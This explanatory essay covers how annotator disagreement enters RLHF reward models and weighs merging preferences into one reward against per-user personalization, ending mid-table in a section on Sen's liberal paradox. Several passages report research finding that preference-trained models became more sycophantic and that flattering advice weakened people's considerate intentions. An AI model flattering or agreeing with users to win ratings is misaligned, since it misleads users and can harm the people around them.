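# Merging annotators' conflicting preferences into one reward, or keeping them for users to choose from

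## How disagreement among annotators reaches a reward model

Companies train AI chat models in two broad steps. A model first learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then adjust it to give answers people want. They learn much of what people want from annotators, who read two answers to the same question and say which is better. Annotators often disagree. A developer can merge their judgments into a single standard and train one model for everybody, or keep the differing judgments apart and let each user have the version that fits. The choice depends partly on what the disagreement consists of and how much of it remains after training.

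### From a comparison to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide it into three stages: annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the AI model to score highly with the reward model. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number, the reward. The AI model being trained is called the policy because, for this purpose, it is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

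Annotators supply choices and the reward model returns numbers, so a formula has to connect the two. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so adding ten to both rewards does not change the probability.

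Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and four annotators compare an answer of 356 words with one of 53. Three prefer the long answer. The reward model is trained to assign rewards that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For this pair alone, the best rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1 (for example, 1.6 and 0.5), because the formula then gives a 75% probability that an annotator prefers the long answer. A real reward model is a neural network that has to fit thousands of pairs at once, so no pair gets exactly the gap that suits it best. Training the policy on these rewards then makes the long answer more probable for every user who asks. The fourth annotator's vote narrows the gap, but the reward model has no information about who cast it or why. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but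 isn't available to the reward model.

Many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before training, so a vote of three to one looks the same as a vote of four to nothing. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on majority labels and on vote shares. Majority labels produced wider gaps between the two answers' rewards and tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable. Vote shares preserve some of the disagreement, but only as a smaller gap, which may mean either that everyone finds the two answers about equally good or that people feel strongly in opposite directions. Over many pairs, votes pooled this way can rank answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would.

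### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is error, as when an annotator tires, reads carelessly or misses a false statement. Some comes from the task, as when a question has two sensible readings and each answer addresses one of them. Some is taste, and some reflects values, as when one annotator thinks a model should refuse a request and another sees no harm in it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the causes into those in the data, the task and the annotators. They also distinguish random variation from systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn.

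Annotators are also more likely to disagree when two texts are close in quality. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reexamined a 2020 dataset of summary comparisons in which annotators agreed 72% of the time overall. Votes split 11 to 11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 votes went to the same summary of a post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor argue that the difference in quality between the two texts largely drives agreement. If so, an even split often means only that the two texts were about equally good.

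An 11–11 vote could come from annotators' errors or from two camps with firm, opposing preferences. Averaging is the right way to handle error, because more votes bring the result closer to what people really prefer. With two camps, more votes only give a more precise estimate of each camp's size.

### The "Diverging Preferences" study

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to find out what the disagreement consists of. The researchers obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose creators had previously published only merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, saying which answer was better or that the two were tied, and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1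 to 5, so the researchers had to infer preferences from the difference in scores. Most of the questions came from real conversations with AI models.

They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, and left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By that measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

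| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Question open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
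| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and the necklace question is one of Zhang and colleagues' examples. Errors contribute to a seventh of the MultiPref cases and a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases. The researchers conclude that individual preferences about things like length, complexity and how to read a vague question influence over 75% of the disagreements. But they assigned the causes themselves by comparing the two answers, and when three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

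They then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested them on held-out pairs. For each pair they recorded the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gave to the answer the reward model scored higher. If a model had learned to reflect disagreement, this probability would be higher where annotators agreed. With majority labels from MultiPref, the average was 0.786 on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice and 0.798 on diverging pairs. It rose to 0.820 where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. On HelpSteer2, the average was slightly higher for agreement than for divergence (0.751 against 0.722). Training on every individual vote lowered the probabilities overall, but on MultiPref the averages for the two groups were still nearly the same (0.669 against 0.663).

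A second test measured how well a small reward gap identifies the divisive pairs, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues designed models to predict a spread of rewards for each answer rather than a single number, and these scored between 0.58 and 0.65. Those scores are modest, but they mean that the text of the answers carries some information about whether people will disagree about them.

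### Does later work agree?

Working with several datasets, Fang and colleagues found in 2026 that Bradley–Terry training expresses disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the rewards of the two responses being compared. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict a whole distribution of rewards more often predicted one with several peaks on HelpSteer2 examples where annotators disagreed more. Some of the disagreement therefore has a structure that a model can learn.

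The claim that most disagreement is not noise is harder to settle, and several results that seem to support it are weaker than they look. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) took the 2,885 pairs on which both members of each group agreed, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. This could reflect a lasting difference between the groups, but a moderate number of near-ties could produce the same figure, since the groups would have opposed each other on half of such pairs if all four annotators had tossed coins.

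In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three answers to each question and three participants judging them. On 79% of 107 questions, a majority accepted more than one answer. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would give about 80%. The paper's examples are therefore more persuasive than the percentage. One is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed with Sabah and Sarawak.

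Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a single forced choice from each anonymous annotator cannot show why annotators disagree. If they split evenly between responses A and B, every annotator may be wavering, half may always choose A and half always B, or all may see a tie and choose at random. The three cases produce identical data, so no analysis can tell them apart. Letting annotators abstain reveals the ties, and asking the same annotator twice reveals persistent disagreement. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals half the persistent disagreement, which ranges from 0 to 1.

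Hardly any preference datasets have annotators judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged some pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where the original preference had been slight, the rate was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. For an evenly split pair, where two different annotators disagree half the time, the 32% reversal rate gives a persistent disagreement of 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36, compared with 1 if nobody changed their answer. Ten people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows how much apparent disagreement can come from people who would answer differently if asked again.

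Ghafouri and colleagues make this objection most forcefully. They searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In a fifth of the 683 cases they found, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated a simple exchange of greetings 10, then 50, then 100. They argue that people often have no opinion before someone asks for one. These inconsistencies also don't cancel out. In a second dataset, on the harmfulness of requests, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower, and removing the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

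Ghafouri and colleagues add that annotators may read the word "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or practical. An annotator with one of these readings would answer the same way every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the instructions rather than personalize the model. That seems only partly right, since someone who takes "helpful" to mean supportive may well want supportive answers.

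The 2024 study's findings on how reward models treat divided votes hold up. Its account of the causes describes well how contested answers differ from each other. Nobody has measured how much of the division in those datasets would remain if the same people judged again.

### Merging preferences or keeping them

Aggregation means merging many people's preferences into one reward or policy that serves all users. The RLHF procedure above is the most common example. Per-user selection means keeping several rewards or policies and giving each user the one that fits.

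Selection can happen in two ways. Under explicit choice, the user picks, for instance through a setting for short answers. Under inferred personalization, the system predicts the user's preference from their behaviour or profile. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, with a reward model that receives each question along with a code for the user's identity and a sample of that user's past interactions. The user never has to state a preference, and may not know that the system has assumed one.

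A developer can keep a distribution of preferences without letting users choose from it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 50% of people want a city to expand its car-free streets broadly, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep the present access for cars. A system that has kept these shares can use them in four ways. It can answer each user from the one perspective selected for that user. It can set out all three positions in every answer. It can give one position at a time, drawn at random in proportion to its share, so that half of its replies favour broad expansion. Or it can merge the three when the question arrives and return a single answer, perhaps the compromise with exemptions.

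Of the four uses, only the one that answers from a selected perspective is per-user selection. The other three apply the same policy to everyone, even though random drawing can give two users different replies. A person in the 20% gets an answer from their own position every time if they can select it, and sees it beside the others if the system shows all three. Under random drawing, they get it in one reply out of five, and after a merger they may never see it.

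Three of these uses match forms of pluralism that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined and later work has adopted. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers; the name comes from the "Overton window" of politically acceptable ideas. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a given perspective or value when someone asks it to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Merging at the last moment matches none of these forms, because the developer still aggregates the preferences, only later.

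Per-user selection needs steerable pluralism, but steerable pluralism doesn't guarantee that users get to choose, because a company could steer a model to one perspective and serve that to everybody. Sorensen and colleagues also note a difficulty with each form of pluralism. Someone must decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless decision presents fringe views as equal to well-supported ones. Someone must also decide which perspectives a model may adopt. And a model that matches a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

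A preference minority consists of people whose preferences few others share, whatever their demographic group. Zhao and colleagues likewise define the disadvantage they study by how rare a user's pattern of preferences is in the training data, and observe that this need not follow demographic lines. The annotator who wanted 53 words about necklaces belongs to a preference minority if most people want 356. Members of a religious community might also belong to one if they share an unusual view of what a model should refuse to discuss. But an ethnic minority whose members want much the same answers as everyone else is not a preference minority. The same person can also be in the minority on length and in the majority on refusals.

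## The case for one shared reward

Some arguments for merging annotators' preferences into one reward apply to everything a model does, even the length of its answers, while others apply only when an answer affects people besides the user.

### Answers that affect other people

If a user prefers short answers and gets them, nobody else has grounds to complain, but a novelist does if a model copies their work. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Those answers may be a good measure of the users' enjoyment, but they don't reflect the writers' interests, and the paper suggests that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

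Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that it should guide whose input counts and how developers combine it. Ideally, in their view, the preferences of everyone a system will affect would count. Since a developer can't ask everyone, it could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives.

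In one of their designs, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer then simulates a panel that matches the affected population and combines the panel's ratings by an explicit rule. Ordinary RLHF also combines ratings, but how much each group's ratings count depends on who happened to annotate.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, concedes most of this argument. Under the paper's "bounded personalization", behaviour that affects other people stays the same for everyone, while style, tone and emphasis can vary. Effects on others are therefore a strong reason for a shared reward, but only for the behaviour that has them, and they don't justify giving everybody answers of the same length. The boundary is hard to draw for political questions, since an answer may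 influence how its reader votes. Gârbacea allows personalization on value-laden topics only with safeguards.

The argument also does not fully fit current practice, because merging annotators' votes gives the novelist no say unless novelists are among the annotators or the annotators judge on their behalf. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a public survey about model behaviour, acknowledges a similar gap. Participants ranked answers by their own preferences, without necessarily considering wider risks such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

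### A fair procedure for those who lose

Any common rule will displease some people. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers need principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than the true moral theory, and that a process giving no party an arbitrary advantage can supply such principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) takes up this idea. Someone who loses a fair vote has a reason to accept the result that someone who dislikes a company's decision does not. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) likewise starts from the premise that people care about how decisions are made as well as how they turn out.

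In principle this argument applies to all model behaviour, but it is persuasive only where people need a single decision. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant. If the diners disagree strongly, they can split up and eat in two places, so nobody has to lose out. The paper lists some drawbacks of doing the same with AI systems. Splitting may divide people unnecessarily, a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may come into conflict. These are weak reasons not to give shorter answers to a user who prefers them.

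### The Collective Constitutional AI trial

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried such a procedure. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model chooses between pairs of answers using a written set of principles, called a constitution. These choices train the reward model, so one constitution produces one shared reward.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The invitation, reproduced in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), said "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on proposed rules and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. After the researchers removed duplicates,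 nonsense and offensive or irrelevant proposals, 275 statements remained.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. The researchers then scored each statement s by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a member of each group agrees:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765, which would have cleared the effective cutoff of 0.723. One with 95% support in the first group and 50% in the second scores 0.475 and fails. If the first group were twice as large, that second statement would still fail, even though 80% of all participants supported it.

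*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because the formula lets a small group block a rule it opposes. But a small group can't obtain a rule that the larger one rejects, and people with a minority preference who are scattered across both groups get no protection.

The cutoff left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

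The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the other) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness by 22 Elo points, a barely significant difference equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

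The trial is good evidence that members of the public can supply principles for a usable model, but weaker evidence for the argument about fair procedures. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the models followed their constitutions, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far models trained this way follow a specific principle. The trial also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. Agreement was high, probably in part because the statements were so general. Few people would vote against "AI should be respectful", and Huang and colleagues accept that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. They also did not test the argument's prediction that participants on the losing side of a vote would accept the outcome.

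### What the companies did next

In OpenAI's 2025 survey, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to questions on which reasonable people might differ. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, postponed some, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It also said that a process with so many automated parts might not be legitimate enough.

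Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move away from a simple list of principles, the format used in the public trial. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the replacement as the company's own vision for the model's values and behaviour. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic), contributors included people inside and outside the company and several of its models. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 users described how they use AI and their hopes and fears for it, but they did not vote on rules (Anthropic, *Societal Impacts*).

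Both companies have consulted the public but kept the final decision for themselves, so neither can yet tell a dissatisfied user that they lost a fair vote.

### A standard the public can inspect

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a single published standard helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and gives them something definite to criticize. The argument applies to all behaviour, since a model that is curt with some users may deserve scrutiny even if it harms nobody else. Personalization makes this scrutiny harder. Ten on/off settings produce 1,024 combinations, and a system that infers preferences may have no list of settings to test.

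Gârbacea replies that a system can personalize its style while keeping the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone, and that models trained on merged preferences already behave inconsistently across users and contexts. OpenAI's Model Spec combines shared standards with personalization, with a few rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults that users can change. The reply works well when users choose their own settings, because testers can try those settings themselves. It is less convincing when the system infers what users want, because a tester might have to reproduce a user's whole history to see what that user sees.

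The public can't inspect a shared reward. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts written principles with "opaque choices by crowdworkers", and a reward model trained on those choices is a neural network with no clauses to dispute. The argument from public inspection therefore supports a shared document, which a developer could use to train a single policy or to set the limits for several.

### A default for unknown users

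A first-time user may have chosen no settings and have no chat history, but the model still has to answer at some length and in some tone. OpenAI describes its defaults as the assistant's "best guess" about what to do when nobody has stated a preference, and merged preferences are an obvious basis for that guess. This argument applies to all behaviour, but most clearly to small matters of style.

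A system needs a starting point, but that doesn't show that the default should resemble an average. If half of users want 50-word answers and half want 350-word answers, a 200-word answer may please hardly anyone. Gârbacea suggests that a system unsure of a user's preference could ask. In its 2025 report, OpenAI describes defaults as powerful but says no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, and raises the possibility of several defaults based on different values. The need for a starting point is also no reason to hold users to the default once they have said what they want.

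### What pooled data can estimate

Conitzer and colleagues also expect input from many people to give more accurate answers to questions of fact. Suppose each annotator picks the true answer 60% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority answer among 11 annotators will be correct about 75% of the time, and among 101 annotators about 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to only one user's ratings would lose this advantage. The argument applies wherever people share a standard, whether or not the answer affects anyone else.

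When annotators don't share a standard for good answers, pooling their judgments can't resolve the disagreement. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, distinguish predicting how people would judge answers they haven't seen from deciding how to combine conflicting judgments, two problems that RLHF research tends to conflate. Focusing on prediction is reasonable if annotators don't meaningfully disagree, but better prediction doesn't determine whose judgment should prevail. Annotators may also be unrepresentative, in which case more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong group's preferences.

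Selecting a reward for each user doesn't rule out pooling data. Gârbacea points to methods that split a reward into a universal part, which everyone's data can inform, and a part specific to each user. But it is hard to know which disagreements belong in which part. Saravanan, Salla and Kota proved that single anonymous choices can't distinguish annotators who waver from annotators split into two firm camps.

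### Agreed norms instead of summed preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep shared standards but stop deriving them from a sum of preferences. The theoretical case for summing comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the AI system and every person satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, that people have the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The system's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

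U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that real people fit these assumptions. A person may find two options impossible to compare, and then no single utility function describes their preferences. Choosing the weights also means comparing one person's gain with another's, which needs a moral justification that the mathematics doesn't provide.

They also object to RLHF adding up annotators' judgments as if they were personal preferences. An annotator who marks one answer as less harmful is usually judging it against a criterion, not reporting a preference. If most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, counting every vote equally will produce a model that misses them too. Giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most may work better, partly because they tend to know more about it.

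Their alternative is contractualist, meaning the standards get their authority from agreement among people who want different things. The standards would depend on a system's role, so a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should serve its user's interests and values without harming others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore favour many AI systems, each bound by standards suited to its work, over a single system that maximizes humanity's combined preferences. They also think this is more realistic, because companies have little incentive to build an impartially benevolent system but can benefit from rules that reduce conflict.

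An agreement depends on who negotiates it and how much power they have, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what would make its terms fair. Their description of annotators also fits a judgment about whether an answer contains an antisemitic trope, which is a question about a standard, better than a choice between 53 and 356 words about necklaces, which is largely a matter of taste. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. For that kind of disagreement, the norm of a good assistant would favour giving each user the length they want.

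## The case for keeping preferences apart and letting users choose

The main argument for letting users choose comes from a position paper by Gârbacea at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Gârbacea argues that merged preferences may not match any actual person's, that people should set their own standards, and that choice helps users with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off.

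### The average user

In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Training on the merged preferences favours directness, so the 40% get a model that doesn't suit them. One person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If people split 60 to 40 on each of ten independent traits, a model trained to match the majority on every trait would suit only 0.6% of people on all ten.

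The same model would still suit a typical person on six of the ten traits. Gârbacea also describes merging inconsistently. In the 60/40 example, it gives most users what they want, but elsewhere in the paper it partly satisfies everyone and fully satisfies no one, like a single shoe size for all humans. The second outcome is possible for response length, where a model can settle between two groups, but not where it must either comply or refuse.

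Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that the minority bears more of the misfit. Suppose a share m of the annotators form a majority that prefers answer A with probability a, while the rest prefer it with probability b. A standard reward model learns the average:

P(A preferred) = m·a + (1 − m)·b

Suppose the majority makes up a share m of annotators and prefers one response to another with probability a, while the minority prefers it with probability b. A single reward model trained on both groups learns the weighted average, ma + (1 − m)b, which is (1 − m)|a − b| away from the majority's true preference and m|a − b| away from the minority's. If a is 90%, b is 20% and the majority makes up 60% of annotators, the model learns 62%, which is 28 points off for the majority and 42 for the minority. If the majority makes up 90%,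 the model learns 83%, and the errors are 7 and 63 points. The rarer a preference is, the worse the shared reward represents it. Li and colleagues accept that one standard may be reasonable for matters such as factual accuracy and safety, where people largely want the same thing.

### Is a shared model good enough?

Hundreds of millions of people use models trained on merged preferences, and many seem content. Gârbacea argues that these users have no personalized model to compare with, and that average satisfaction can be high even when a shared model serves some people badly. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized baselines on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. But those baselines aren't necessarily the best shared models a developer could train.

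Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, made a more useful comparison. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, as its maker released it
- the same model after training on all PRISM participants' ratings pooled together
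- the same model after training on those ratings with a learned code for each participant
- a Llama model that received a written description of the user but no extra training

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.33 points above the original and the personalized model 5.78 points above it. Three quarters of the gain came from training on a diverse group of people, and keeping their preferences apart added only about 1.5 points. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between the pooled and personalized models was not statistically significant. The model with the written description scored 3.61 points below the original, largely because its answers were shorter.

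Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because people with different preferences may also ask about different things, so a pooled model can learn to answer each kind of question the way its usual askers like. The small gap is strong evidence against Gârbacea's claim that a merged reward is "suboptimal for nearly everyone". It is weaker evidence against the point about hidden minorities, because an average over 530 people could hide large gains for a few of them.

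### Cost and unstable preferences

Per-user selection doesn't require a complete model for every user, which would be prohibitively expensive. Gârbacea points to adapters, small sets of extra weights that attach to a shared model, and to a system that serves thousands of them from a single graphics processor. For each user, the personalized model in PRISM-X needed only a code of ten tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

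Collecting the data may be harder. The 1,500 original PRISM participants supplied more than 68,000 ratings, about 46 each, and few ordinary users would volunteer so many. Gârbacea expects the burden to shrink with methods that learn from a handful of examples or well-chosen questions. The average benefit also looks modest. When asked hypothetically what they would pay, the PRISM-X participants offered 43 cents a week more for the personalized model than for the original, and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

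Another objection is that preferences may be too unstable to learn. Gârbacea answers that some preferences last, such as those about communication style, while others change for good reason with the situation, as when someone in a hurry wants less detail. On this view, developers should respond to instability by modeling users better rather than by giving up on personalization. PRISM-X offers some support for this reply. When participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited the text, but mostly in small ways.

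People's judgments of particular answers are less steady than their general statements. Within a single PRISM-X trial, participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time, and Ghafouri and colleagues had already found inconsistent ratings in the original PRISM data. Gârbacea's reply works for preferences that vary with circumstances but not for random inconsistency. If someone judges the same answer differently in the same situation, a more sophisticated model of that person can't predict the difference any better.

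### Setting one's own standards

A few thousand annotators, most of them English-speaking, Western and educated, can shape a model that billions of people use. Gârbacea argues that personalization respects people's autonomy to define their own preferences and values, whereas a shared model imposes the dominant group's norms on them. This argument doesn't depend on personalization making users much more satisfied, since a person may reasonably want to decide how an assistant addresses them even if the default is nearly as pleasant.

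The autonomy argument supports explicit choice much more strongly than inferred personalization. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six ways of personalizing a model on usefulness, comfort and respect for their autonomy. Methods in which users state their preferences or rate answers averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. Participants considered the use of chat history helpful but gave it lower ratings for autonomy. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which tests ways to fit a model to a person's values, treats informed and revocable consent as a precondition for responsible use. It also acknowledges that a model's ability to match someone's values can't be separated from its ability to persuade them.

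Gârbacea concedes that personalization can reduce autonomy too. Autonomy includes the capacity to revise one's preferences, and a system that satisfies people's present preferences too well may leave them few occasions to question them. PRISM-X found that training on people's ratings, whether pooled or personalized, made the models more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), and that participants gave more sycophantic conversations higher ratings. People may rate a short conversation by a different standard from the one they would choose on reflection.

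Gârbacea responds to the objection that personalized models make manipulation easier by arguing that merging is also a form of manipulation, because it pushes everyone towards majority norms. This stretches the meaning of "manipulation", since a shared default can be unfair to a user without exploiting anything the system knows about them.

### When does selection leave nobody worse off?

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Gârbacea claims that personalization is one, because it serves people with minority preferences much better without serving the majority worse.

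Letting users choose can help some of them without making the others worse off. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users want long answers, 100 want short ones, and a shared model gives everyone long answers. If the developer adds a setting for short answers, the 100 can use it and the 900 can ignore it. This assumes that an answer affects only the person who receives it, that the system identifies each user's preference correctly, and that nobody minds what other people's assistants tell them.

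Now suppose that the system guesses who wants short answers and is right for 95% of the people in each group. The number of users who get the length they want rises from 900 to 950, but 45 people who used to get long answers now get short ones, so this is an overall gain but not a Pareto improvement. At 85% accuracy, only 850 users get what they want, fewer than under the shared model. To do better overall, the system's accuracy must exceed the majority's share of users, which here is 90%, so it is hard to help a small minority by guessing. With an explicit setting, nobody in the majority gets short answers because of a wrong guess, although members of the minority who never find the setting gain nothing.

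Personalization can make answers worse in other ways. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) compared methods that adapt a model to each user's sensitivity to toxic language without retraining it, and found that better adaptation may reduce fluency or knowledge. In the study of value profiles, personalization improved the model's fit to all the values tested, but the fit remained worse for self-enhancement values than for prosocial ones.

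The assumption that an answer affects only its user often fails when people ask for advice. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister and likes being told they are right may welcome an answer that makes the quarrel worse. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. They report that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek it from other humans. They also cite experiments in which sycophantic advice weakened people's intentions to behave considerately in conflicts.

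A shared model can harm the sister too, and Akbulut and colleagues attribute several of the changes they observed mainly to repeated use rather than personalization. The Pareto claim fails only if the personalized answer leaves her worse off than the shared one. Gârbacea's bounded personalization doesn't fully rule this out, because it lets tone and emphasis vary, and those may be what affects the other person when the advice is about a quarrel.

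### Sen's liberal paradox

Other people may object to an answer even if it affects only its user. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed how such objections can bring personal freedom into conflict with unanimous agreement. His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

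| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |

Each man now gets one protected choice, a decision about his own reading that nobody else can overrule. The group's ranking must also satisfy Pareto optimality, which means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the ranking must put the preferred option higher.

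1. Prude decides between reading the book and no one reading it. He prefers no one, so "no one reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd decides between reading it and no one reading it. He prefers to read, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "no one reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so Pareto optimality ranks it higher.

The group therefore ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", "Lewd reads" above "no one reads", and "no one reads" above "Prude reads". Whichever option it picks, another ranks higher. Sen's theorem shows more generally that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can both satisfy Pareto optimality and give at least two people a protected choice each.

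The cycle depends on each man caring about what the other reads. If Prude cared only about what he read himself, he would prefer "Lewd reads" to "Prude reads". The two would no longer agree on step 3, and Lewd would get the book. The economist Julian Blau proved in 1975 that the paradox arises only when people have such "nosy" preferences.

### Objecting to other people's assistants

A similar conflict can arise between two users of AI models. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about politics, and each can choose an assistant that supports their opinions or one that raises objections to them. Each prefers to hear support, but cares even more that the other hears objections.

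| Outcome | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
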